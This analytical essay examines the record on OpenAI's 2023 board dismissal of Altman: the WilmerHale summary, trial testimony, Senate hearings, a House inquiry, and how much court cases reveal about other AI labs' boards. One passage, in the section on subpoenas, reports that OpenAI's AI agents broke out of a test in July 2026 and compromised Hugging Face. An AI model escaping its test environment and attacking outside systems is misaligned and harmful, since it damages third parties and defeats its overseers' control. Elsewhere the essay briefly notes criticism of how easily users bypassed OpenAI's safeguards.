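The sworn record explains more than the summary does about why the board failed to foresee the upheaval. Murati testified that she was worried about the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times. She learned of the decision the night before the board announced it, so it would be useful to know whether she warned the directors then. Employees also had money at stake. According to eDiscovery Today, the investment firm Thrive put a deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The post describes an $86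 billion investment, but that figure was OpenAI's valuation in a planned sale of employees' shares. Directors who thought mainly about their relationship with Altman could easily have overlooked how a delayed share sale would affect staff opinion.

### Findings about belief and findings about conduct

The old board's announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour. WilmerHale, working for the board that had kept him on, concluded that the announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". People who quote the review's summary in Altman's defence often leave out this finding.

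This counts against theories that the directors hid their real motive, such as a wish to hand the company to Anthropic. It does not establish that Altman misled them, because a statement can accurately report why four people acted even if all four were mistaken about the facts. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying in a May 2024 interview, after the investigation had closed, that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board". The summary neither confirms nor rejects that charge. If the firm decided whether particular statements by Altman were false, the committee did not publish the answer.

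"Breakdown in trust" is similarly neutral, since trust can break down because one person lied or because the others were too suspicious. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever, in his memo to the directors, blamed Altman's pattern of lying for a loss of trust and productivity. The committee took no position on whether he was right.

The summary also gives no findings about Brockman's conduct or his relations with the board, only about Altman's. Yet Brockman's removal from the board was within WilmerHale's scope, and Sutskever had sent the directors a separate memo criticising him. The committee nevertheless expressed full confidence in both men. Either the firm made no findings about Brockman or the committee chose not to publish them.

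### What "did not mandate removal" means

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive for almost any honest reason, including a loss of confidence that it cannot prove was justified. The finding that the old directors acted within their "broad discretion" therefore means only that they met a low standard. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal, but that is a very high standard, because conduct mandates removal only if no responsible board could have kept him.

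The summary does not answer the question most people care about, which lies between the two: whether dismissing Altman was a good decision given what the directors knew. A board could accept every finding in the summary and still think that he deserved to go, or that the directors should have warned him first and kept him if he improved. The wording helped Taylor and Summers because it condemned neither the dismissal nor the return. It may also accurately state what the firm concluded.

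Schizer, the nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, came closest to contradicting the committee's conclusion under oath. According to the Mendocino Voice, Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about it, and Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct. But the assumption about the missing review is doubtful, and a board can refuse to accept conduct by reprimanding an executive or putting him under closer supervision. Schizer's opinion shows that a well-qualified person could apply a stricter standard than the committee did, but not that the committee's conclusion was wrong on the facts WilmerHale had.

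### Dangerous products and candour about safety

The finding that has caused the most confusion is that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Concerns about product safety could mean two things. Directors might fear that a particular model would hurt people, or that their chief executive was giving them unreliable information about how the company checked its models, whether or not any model was dangerous.

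There is little evidence that the board removed Altman over safety. Emmett Shear, who replaced him for two days, wrote publicly when he took the job that he had asked about the board's reasoning, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear was repeating what others had told him, but he wrote this before WilmerHale was hired. No director from that board is on record as testifying that they dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous release.

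The sworn evidence for the second worry is much stronger. Toner said in her deposition that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters. McCauley agreed that Altman's alleged misstatements about safety approvals were among the reasons for the dismissal. Both complaints fit the finding about lost trust, but they concern an alleged lack of candour about safety in particular.

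Toner's dispute with Altman over her October 2023 paper has the same mixture. The paper mentioned criticism of how easily users could get around the safeguards on OpenAI's products. Altman told her he was concerned about its content at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. They disagreed over whether a director should publish such criticism of product safety.

Local News Matters reports that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. If accurate, this would tie safety more closely to the board's own dealings with Altman than Murati's testimony does, since she described what he had told her. But the report paraphrases a video, and it also says the model was released without a safety review, which Murati's evidence contradicts. The transcript of Toner's deposition needs checking before anyone treats Altman's reported remark as a false statement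 to the directors.

The committee's sentence can therefore be literally true and still mislead, because a reader who knew nothing else would conclude that safety had no part in the dismissal. The committee could have written more clearly that the directors were not reacting to a particular dangerous product, but had come to doubt what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. WilmerHale may have put it that way in its briefings. The committee had reasons to prefer the shorter version, since customers and regulators would be reassured to hear that no product was at issue.

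*The Wall Street Journal* reported in late February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The finding that the dismissal had nothing to do with statements to investors was published about a week later, so it was also useful to the company. Nothing in the main trial testimony suggests that it was false.

### What each source is good for

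Unlike the litigants, WilmerHale could interview Kwon about what he had told Altman, ask D'Angelo why he voted as he did, and return to a witness when a document raised a new question. It also had no seven-hour limit on questioning a witness. Its files are probably better than anything in the public record for the directors' private messages and the accounts of people who never testified. The firm also began work within a month of the events, while the depositions came almost two years later.

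But an outsider can use almost none of this. The committee controlled the scope of the inquiry and decided what to publish, and its summary doesn't attribute any finding to a witness or document. Witnesses told the firm about the dismissal, the firm reported to the committee, and the committee published a summary, which is the only one of these accounts a reader can inspect.

The lawsuit has the opposite faults. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that made Altman seem dishonest, while OpenAI's wanted the old board to seem careless, and neither side had to give a balanced history. Still, a reader can see what each witness was asked, notice when one hesitated, and compare the answers with emails. Toner conceded under questioning that the directors had not heard Altman's side, although the admission reflected somewhat badly on her. The committee gave no such support for its finding on the same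 point.

The testimony deserves more weight than the summary where they conflict and the witness was present. The summary is most useful where it goes against its sponsor's interest, such as its finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately.

Taylor has also vouched for Altman under oath, testifying that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note detailing them, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman. Taylor joined the board after the crisis, so his testimony is first-hand evidence only of how Altman has treated the new directors. It provides little evidence about the complaints WilmerHale investigated, which concerned his treatment of the previous directors. On the day the committee released the summary, OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new governance guidelines. These changes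 suggest that someone had found weaknesses in those areas, although the company did not connect the changes to any finding.

Zilis was blunter about the inquiry than any other former director who testified at the trial. She objected that the directors who voted against Altman had been "expelled". Field and Lopatto report that her greatest concern was that the firm OpenAI had hired did not, in her view, tell the public what really happened. She had left the board months before the dismissal and had no known access to the findings, and her ties to Musk gave her a motive to criticize OpenAI. She also blamed the wrong party, because a law firm cannot publish a client's confidential findings without permission. Her complaint is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which told the public what its committee had concluded but left out the evidence.

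### The case for keeping it confidential

OpenAI had respectable reasons not to publish the review. Some of the people WilmerHale interviewed had accused their chief executive of dishonesty and still worked for him in March 2024. Murati, the source of most of Sutskever's screenshots, was one of them. Employees are likely to tell an inquiry less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper. Publishing accusations that a law firm could not confirm would also be unfair to the accused.

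Litigation was another reason not to publish the full review. Musk had filed his first lawsuit about a week before the summary appeared. A detailed report would have given his lawyers a list of witnesses and weak points, and publishing it might have waived the company's privilege over some of the underlying material.

These arguments justify withholding names and interview notes, but they do little to justify a summary that gives no dates for anything before the dismissal. OpenAI could have stated whether the directors had been told about ChatGPT's launch, or whether Altman had misreported another director's views, without identifying a junior employee. An oral report protects the company further because it leaves nothing that a court could order it to hand over or an insider could leak, but it also prevents anyone from checking later whether the summary was faithful.

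### What General Motors published

General Motors took a different course in 2014. That year it began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. People had died in crashes, and some GM employees had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. The company hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

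Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) is more than 300 pages long. His team interviewed over 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents in under three months. GM released the report in June 2014, with some redactions.

| | Valukas report | WilmerHale review |
|---|---|---|
| Client | General Motors | A committee of OpenAI's board |
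| Interviews | More than 230 people | "Dozens" of interviews |
| Documents | More than 41 million collected | More than 30,000 reviewed |
| Form of the findings | Written report | Apparently oral briefings |
| What the public received | Most of the report | A summary of about 400 words |

The document totals are not comparable, because collecting a file is not the same as reading it and GM was a vastly larger company. The more revealing difference is that readers can check Valukas's findings. He named engineers and lawyers, quoted their emails and set out who attended which meetings. He traced how staff had classified stalling as a customer convenience issue, which made it seem less urgent. He also found that nobody had told the directors about the switch problem until early 2014. A reader who doubts that finding can look at which committees met and what management sent them.

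Publishing the report did not make Valukas independent of GM. His firm had worked for the company before, and the report largely cleared its most senior executives. Senator Richard Blumenthal called it "the best report money can buy", a criticism he could make because the report was public. The following year federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator, and the company agreed to forfeit $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Anyone can compare the facts GM admitted in that agreement with those Valukas reported.

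GM's experience also weakens the argument about privilege. Crash victims' lawyers demanded the notes and memoranda from Valukas's interviews, arguing among other things that GM had given up its protection by publishing the report. In January 2015 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that the interview materials remained protected. A court in California might have decided differently, so OpenAI would still have taken a risk by publishing the WilmerHale review.

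A safety regulator, congressional committees and grieving families were demanding an explanation from GM, and its report concerned a defect in cars that people were still driving. OpenAI's inquiry looked to many people like a personnel dispute, and nobody with power over the company publicly insisted on seeing the findings. A report as long as Valukas's would have been excessive for OpenAI, but ten pages with dates, the disputed statements and the firm's view of each would have let readers check the finding about product safety against McCauley's six incidents.

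## What statements to Congress add

The public has learned far less about OpenAI's board from Congress than from the lawsuit. Altman and Toner have both testified before the same Senate subcommittee, and a House committee has asked OpenAI for documents about conflicts of interest. Hearings are a poor way to find out what directors decided, though people often cite the official transcripts because they are free and easy to quote.

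### How a hearing differs from a deposition

A witness at a hearing usually submits a prepared statement, reads out a short version and then takes questions from each member in turn. Members typically get about five minutes each and may spend much of that making a speech. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of the hearing of 16 May 2023, at which Altman testified. Senator Lindsey Graham gave him one minute to explain how AI could change warfare. Senator Marsha Blackburn ran out of time just as he began to answer her question about privacy. The lawyers who questioned Sutskever, by contrast, had most of a day and could return to a subject hours later.

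A congressional hearing has no opposing lawyer trying to win a case, and members of Congress seldom have a witness's private messages. The contents pages of the 2023 hearing record list letters from interest groups and one report of more than 1,200 pages, but no company minutes or emails. Senators can send written questions afterwards, as four did to Altman, but a witness can have a lawyer help answer them.

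The prepared statement is the most polished part of congressional testimony. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) begins with OpenAI's founding belief in the possibilities of safe AI. OpenAI's web copy is dated five weeks after the hearing, so the version that starts on page 58 of the official record is safer to cite.

Committee staff can also question a witness in private for hours and keep a transcript, a format much closer to a deposition. No such transcript from an OpenAI director has become public.

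### The law on false statements to Congress

Only some committees swear in their witnesses. The Judiciary Committee customarily does, and the record shows that Altman took the oath, so the general perjury statute applied to his answers. The statute applies only if the committee was properly sitting. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had not proved that enough members were present when the witness testified.

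Even unsworn witnesses can be prosecuted under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the government. The maximum sentence is five years in most cases. For Congress, the section covers only administrative paperwork and statements made in an "investigation or review" under a committee's authority. A formal committee inquiry clearly qualifies, but lawyers could dispute whether a general policy hearing does. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under this section in 2018 over a written statement he had sent to two congressional committees. Whoever writes a company's letter to a committee therefore takes some legal risk, even without an oath.

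Neither law requires a witness to volunteer information. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out concealment convictions because the defendant, who had answered officials' questions, had no legal duty to disclose the facts he left out. A witness can therefore answer a senator truthfully and still omit the most important fact.

### Altman's answer about equity

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would impose on AI, and Altman proposed a licensing agency. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. When Altman said he loved his current job, Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?"

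"No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied.

"Really?" Kennedy asked, and Altman said, "Yes." Kennedy said, "That's interesting. You need a lawyer." Altman asked, "I need a what?" Kennedy told him he needed "a lawyer or an agent", and Altman said, "I'm doing this because I love it." Kennedy's turn ended there, and the next senator asked about AI-generated songs and harmful content.

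On 12 May 2026 Altman told jurors in Oakland that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Bloomberg Law adds that he has repeatedly denied having a direct stake. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo challenged the truthfulness of Altman's earlier Senate testimony because Altman had not mentioned the indirect interest in it.

The case against Altman starts with Kennedy's question, which was about money in general, not specifically about shares. Someone who hears that a chief executive earns enough for health insurance and has no equity will conclude that he gains nothing if the company succeeds. Kennedy's follow-up, "Really?", gave Altman an easy chance to qualify his answer. Tech Brew went further and wrote that he had denied having an equity stake when "it now appears" he had one.

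But an interest in a fund that owns part of a company is different from owning shares in the company, and many people would leave it out of a quick answer. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that five weeks after the hearing, Altman described his only possible gain as an "immaterial" fraction of an investment through Y Combinator. The article also says he had told *The New York Times* much the same in March, before he testified, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to hide the interest from senators.

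Later events support his denial of a direct stake. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 investors were worried that he had no equity. Taylor said at the time that the board had discussed giving him some but had not decided.

On this evidence, Altman's answer was accurate about direct equity but incomplete about his financial interests. The omission is weak evidence that he meant to deceive the Senate. Its importance depends partly on the size of the interest, which Altman himself called "immaterial." OpenAI's value has since risen from $27 billion to hundreds of billions, so even a tiny fraction could now be worth a lot.

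The answer also bears on how the board worked. OpenAI wanted most of its directors to be independent of the company, and Robison writes that Altman, who was a director, at first chose to hold no stake for that reason. To judge whether he met that standard, the other directors would have needed to know about his Y Combinator interest. Neither the hearing nor the press accounts of the trial establish whether they knew.

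### What the cross-examination added

The Senate transcript recorded the exact words of a sworn statement, so Molo could compare them with a particular fact. His general questions about honesty were less productive. When he asked if Altman always told the truth, he got an answer almost anyone could give. Altman said he was sure there were "some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

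Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief that Molo had put "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" to him. That may be true of some of the questions, but Altman confirmed the indirect interest. The main reports don't include its value or the date he acquired it. Altman also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. That testimony can be checked against the board's conflict declarations if they ever become public.

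Toner also said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he was claiming to have no financial interest in the company (Fortune, 2024). The fund invested in other AI companies and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023. Axios (2024) found that Altman was its legal owner, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to start. Altman gave up control of the fund in 2024.

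Owning the fund did not give Altman equity in OpenAI, so it does not make his Senate answer false. His ownership matters more to the board dispute than his Y Combinator interest does, because a director has complained about not being told of it. OpenAI's explanation to Axios covers why he owned the fund but not why the board didn't know.

### Toner's Senate testimony

Toner testified to the same subcommittee on 17 September 2024, at a hearing on the views of AI insiders. Her prepared statement was almost entirely about policy. She argued that outsiders underestimate how seriously the leading companies take the goal of building artificial general intelligence, and she asked Congress for measures including transparency rules, outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Her time as an OpenAI director gave senators a reason to listen to her, but her statement was not an account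 of how the board decided to dismiss Altman.

Toner's detailed allegations against Altman come chiefly from the podcast, where she was not under oath, and from her sworn deposition. The hearing's subject is enough to explain why they are not in her Senate testimony. Anyone who reads that she "told the Senate" that Altman misled the board should check the hearing transcript for the passage, because the writer may have confused the hearing with the podcast or the deposition.

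William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified beside her, described weaknesses in the company's internal security. His testimony is useful evidence about OpenAI, but he had not been a director and could not describe the board's deliberations.

### The House Oversight inquiry

The closest Congress has come to asking for OpenAI's board records is a letter of 8 May 2026 from James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee. As Wieder noted in the *Los Angeles Times*, he sent it while the trial was under way. The House Oversight Committee (2026) was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which they hold stakes. It asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May:

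- a briefing from a senior legal officer, or another officer responsible for the audit committee that reviews directors' and executives' conflicts of interest
- all documents and communications since 2015 about that audit committee
- all documents and communications since 2015 about its conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers, past and present

Comer's main example was the fusion company Helion. He cited reporting that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. This proposal is separate from the energy supply agreement that Zilis described. According to GeekWire, Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021 and had chaired its board. The letter also repeats a report that some employees avoided a Slack channel about the proposed investment because they feared their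 comments might end up in court. If so, the written record of the proposal will leave out some of the discussion.

The letter takes its factual claims from *The Wall Street Journal*, a Reuters story about the trial and a Forbes profile. It includes no evidence gathered by the committee, so it can't corroborate those claims. It also repeats a claim that the old board asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments. That explanation is too simple, because Toner testified that there was no single cause, and none of the six incidents McCauley accepted concerned Altman's personal investments.

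Comer requested the material but did not subpoena it, so OpenAI could decline without being in contempt of Congress. The deadline passed four days after the verdict. The House Oversight Committee has published its letter, but no reply from OpenAI, briefing transcript, document or report has become public. OpenAI may have cooperated privately, since committees often receive briefings without announcing them. The committee lists its letters on its website, which is the first place to look for a follow-up. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the new House would then have to take up any inquiry again.

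Even a full reply would leave out much about the dispute, including the directors' messages about removing Altman, which the request doesn't cover. OpenAI's new board created the audit committee after Altman returned, so the committee's papers would mostly show how the company handles conflicts of interest now. The older policies could show what Altman was supposed to disclose in 2023.

### What a subpoena could obtain

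Congress can do much more, as a Senate investigation of Enron shows. After the energy company collapsed in 2001, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issued more than 50 subpoenas, read the board's minutes and presentations, and interviewed 13 current and former directors. In its July 2002 report, the subcommittee described what the directors had learned at particular meetings. It found that they had let the chief financial officer run private funds that did business with Enron, despite the obvious conflict of interest, and had then supervised the arrangement poorly.

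A committee that investigated OpenAI in the same way could demand the board's minutes, the audit committee's conflict reviews and the directors' messages from November 2023. It could question D'Angelo in private for longer than a hearing allows. It could also ask for WilmerHale's interview notes. Congress has long maintained that it does not have to honour attorney-client privilege, although committees often do and the courts have not settled the matter. The protective order in *Musk v. Altman* would not stop a committee from publishing what it obtained directly from OpenAI.

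Congress's power to compel evidence has limits. A subpoena needs a legislative purpose, which is why Comer's letter mentions possible laws on nonprofit audits. Enforcing one against an unwilling company can take months or years. The majority party also controls the process. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but could not call a hearing themselves.

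Congress's more recent questions to OpenAI have mostly concerned its AI agents, which broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry in September. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI's "leadership" had approved restarting the tests without understanding what the agents were doing. "Leadership" could mean executives, directors or both. Minutes of Kolter's Safety and Security Committee from that month would show whether any director knew, and Hawley's subcommittee is better placed to get them than a private litigant suing over donations.

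Insiders could also come forward without a subpoena. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. An employee who had briefed the directors could tell a committee what the directors were told.

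## Why the record says little about other AI labs

OpenAI is the only leading AI lab whose directors have publicly testified about why they removed their chief executive. Other labs' boards may have argued just as much, but a boardroom argument reaches a court only if several unlikely things happen together, as they did in *Musk v. Altman*.

### What it took to open OpenAI's boardroom

A plaintiff needs standing (the legal right to bring a claim), money and a reason to sue, and the case must make the board's discussions relevant. Musk's donations gave him standing, he could pay lawyers for two years, and he owned a competitor. His claims also put Altman's honesty at issue, which made his dismissal as CEO relevant. Neither side settled. A settlement a month before the trial would have prevented most of the live testimony.

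At an ordinary company, the most likely plaintiff is a shareholder, and in Delaware even one with very few shares can sue. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay. At the 2022 trial, Musk and several Tesla directors had to explain under oath how the board had negotiated the package. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay in 2025, but the testimony remains public.

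Founder control makes a court record of board decisions less likely. Outside shareholders can't elect a critic to the board if the founder fills its seats, and a director who loses an argument may just leave. A private company also has few investors, and most of them would rather see its value rise than sue it. Arbitration clauses can move the remaining disputes into private hearings that have no public docket.

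The table lists separately what court cases have shown about executives and about boards at four other labs. It covers the best-known material, and the full dockets may contain more.

| Lab | Evidence about management | Evidence about a board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Executives' declarations against the Defense Department; a remark by its chief executive about buying books | No known testimony from directors or trustees about governance |
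| Google DeepMind | Testimony on AI training in the Google search case | None known on DeepMind's governance |
| xAI | Musk's testimony and his lawyers' filings | None known on its directors' deliberations |
| Meta | Messages about using pirated books | A former director's testimony on privacy; none known on AI |

### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic would make the most useful comparison with OpenAI because it, too, gave people without a financial stake power over its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.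 In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

Directors sign a registration statement, and investors can sue over material errors in it, though it is not sworn testimony. It is good evidence of who holds which votes but much weaker evidence of how the trustees have used their power or whether they have ever disagreed with the founders.

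Some of the rules were private too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on 7 October that the trust agreement was not public and that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation had referred to a secret list of matters that needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by investors. Companies normally file their main governing documents as exhibits when they go public, so the S-1 exhibits are the place to check whether the trust agreement has since been published.

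In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its model Claude. Anthropic's executives filed sworn declarations about their negotiations with officials and the business the company stood to lose, both of which they knew about first-hand. A board would normally discuss a dispute of that size, but the parts of the declarations that drew attention were about management's dealings rather than the directors'. The full declarations are worth searching for any mention of the board or the Trust.

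In a copyright suit by authors against Anthropic, a judge's 2025 order quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase about the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. The phrase is evidence of his attitude, but it doesn't show that he raised the matter with the board. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no trial explored who else had known. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, music publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. Their lawyers have a reason to ask how far up the company the decisions about copying went.

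Legal filings from the Google search antitrust case, which *The New York Times* obtained in 2025, showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings. The best testimony about Anthropic's leaders in a boardroom negotiation still comes from OpenAI's former directors, who described the brief talks in November 2023 about merging the two companies.

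Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 makes a shareholder suit more likely. Its new investors can ask for formal board records under section 220. Delaware also bars its corporations from forcing shareholders to arbitrate internal corporate claims, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A court could still decide that federal arbitration law overrides the ban.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission. Shareholders of a listed Delaware company can sue over that balance if they hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, $2 million is about 22,500 shares, which many investment funds could hold. But investors mostly sue after losing money, so the first case is more likely to follow a fall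 in the share price than a dispute over the mission.

### xAI's benefit status and SpaceX's bylaws

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder. It gave up that status in May 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting adds that xAI never published the expected reports, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in filings against OpenAI in May 2025.

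The state record is better evidence of xAI's legal form than the lawyer's description, which was a year out of date. The lawyer apparently didn't know about the change, which suggests that xAI had drawn little attention to it. Neither document shows whether xAI's directors debated the decision, or even whether anyone other than Musk had a real say in it.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, and sold shares to the public that June. Anyone who wants to sue over how directors supervise xAI must now usually do so as a SpaceX shareholder. Musk controls the election of SpaceX's directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Musk's arrangement to the Anthropic founders' share, but SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

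SpaceX's arbitration clause, which attracted a lot of comment, is a fallback. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that the bylaws send disputes about the company's internal affairs to the Texas Business Court, without a jury, and that arbitration applies only if a court finally rules that a dispute doesn't belong there. The Texas court is public, so a suit that went ahead there could still produce exhibits and testimony.

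Few suits are likely to get that far. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX bars shareholders with less than 3 percent of its shares from suing on the company's behalf. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* puts the value of such a holding at roughly $53 billion. A shareholder with a stake as small as Tornetta's could not bring such a suit. According to The Texas Lawbook, the Texas law that allows this threshold also narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records. This makes it harder to collect evidence before suing.

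Public companies have to announce some of their boards' actions. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX confirmed in a filing that its board had formed a committee to consider combining with Tesla. The filing establishes that the board took a formal step, but not what the directors thought of the idea.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it has no outside shareholders. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google and failed. This was a serious dispute about who should control advanced AI, much like the one at OpenAI in 2017, but nobody sued, and the public has no sworn account of it.

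In the Google search case, DeepMind vice-president Eli Collins testified in 2025 about which web content Google could use to train AI for its search products. The government wanted to know whether Google's power in search would carry over into AI, so its lawyers had little reason to ask how DeepMind was governed. Emails in *Musk v. Altman* also mention DeepMind, but they record what OpenAI's founders feared about it as a competitor.

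Exhibits from a copyright suit against Meta include an internal message that the AI team had approval to use a library of pirated books after the question had gone up to "MZ". The message is evidence of an executive's approval. Although Mark Zuckerberg is chairman as well as chief executive, the message doesn't show that the board made the decision, because it doesn't mention the other directors.

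Shareholders sued Meta's directors over Facebook's handling of users' data. The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025, and a former director testified on the first day. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg took the stand. His voting control had not prevented the suit, but the settlement ended the public questioning. No comparable testimony about Meta's AI decisions appears to be public.

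### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government agency can question executives without owning shares or having a personal grievance. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported on 15 October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency, which had begun its investigation that summer, confirmed to CBS News that it was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

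The FTC demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify, the same day the company began pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

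This testimony will probably be about management. The FTC is asking whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and press descriptions of the demands don't mention board minutes. The FTC could still ask an executive under oath when the directors learned of an incident.

The public may never see testimony from an FTC investigation. FTC staff question witnesses in closed hearings, with a court reporter present. Federal law generally stops the agency from releasing material it compels people or companies to provide in an investigation, and exempts that material from freedom-of-information requests. The secrecy protects companies that had to hand over trade secrets before anyone accused them of breaking the law. If the FTC and a company settle, the agency normally publishes its complaint and the agreed order, but not the transcripts.

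Testimony to the FTC can become public if the agency sues and relies on it, or if a company resists the agency in court. In 2023 Musk's company X asked a federal court to end an FTC privacy order and block his deposition. Government lawyers opposed the request in a public filing that quoted former employees' testimony about how Musk had run the company. Hixson, the magistrate judge from *Musk v. Altman*, denied the request.

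Congress can also obtain FTC material and publish it, and private plaintiffs can ask a company for its own copies. The agency occasionally releases confidential material by mistake, as it did when it answered a records request with every other page of a staff report on Google. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote about those pages in 2015.

### Comparing boards when most disputes stay private

Unequal disclosure can make identical boards look very different. Suppose two boards each have four serious disputes, and each dispute has an 80 percent chance of becoming public at the first board but a 10 percent chance at the second. These numbers are invented, and the last two rows of the table assume that whether one dispute becomes public doesn't affect the chances for the others.

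| | First board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disputes | 4 | 4 |
| Expected number the public sees | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Chance that the public sees none | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% | 0.9⁴ = about 66% |
| Chance that the public sees at least one | 99.84% | about 34% |

The first board appears to have eight times as many disputes as the other. The other board would need 32 disputes before the public could expect to see 3.2 of them. If the first lab were a nonprofit and the other a benefit corporation with a trust, an observer might conclude that nonprofit control causes conflict, even though the two boards had argued equally often.

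Fortune's (2026) comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic counts only the trouble that outsiders could see, though the contrast may be real. Reporting on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the magazine described three companies that had given a guardian of their mission power over investors. One had failed spectacularly, OpenAI had "already melted down once", and Anthropic had just filed to go public.

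Researchers could correct the comparison between labs by dividing each lab's visible disputes by the share of its disputes that become public, but nobody knows that share. One visible dispute suggests ten in total if the share is 10 percent, and twenty if it is 5 percent. The share also depends on a lab's legal form, which helps determine who can sue. Researchers therefore can't adjust for disclosure separately and attribute the remaining difference to governance.

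Disputes also tend to become public together. Musk's suit exposed arguments about Altman's removal, the Helion contract and the launch of ChatGPT, none of which was the reason he sued. If a board's disputes either all become public or all stay hidden, the expected numbers stay at 3.2 and 0.4, but the other board appears to have had no disputes 90 percent of the time.

A fairer test uses events that no lab could hide for long. The dismissal of a chief executive would become public at any of these companies, with or without a lawsuit. Only OpenAI's board has dismissed one, so OpenAI does differ from the others in this respect. But a single dismissal among five labs is too little evidence to show that OpenAI's legal form caused the dismissal.
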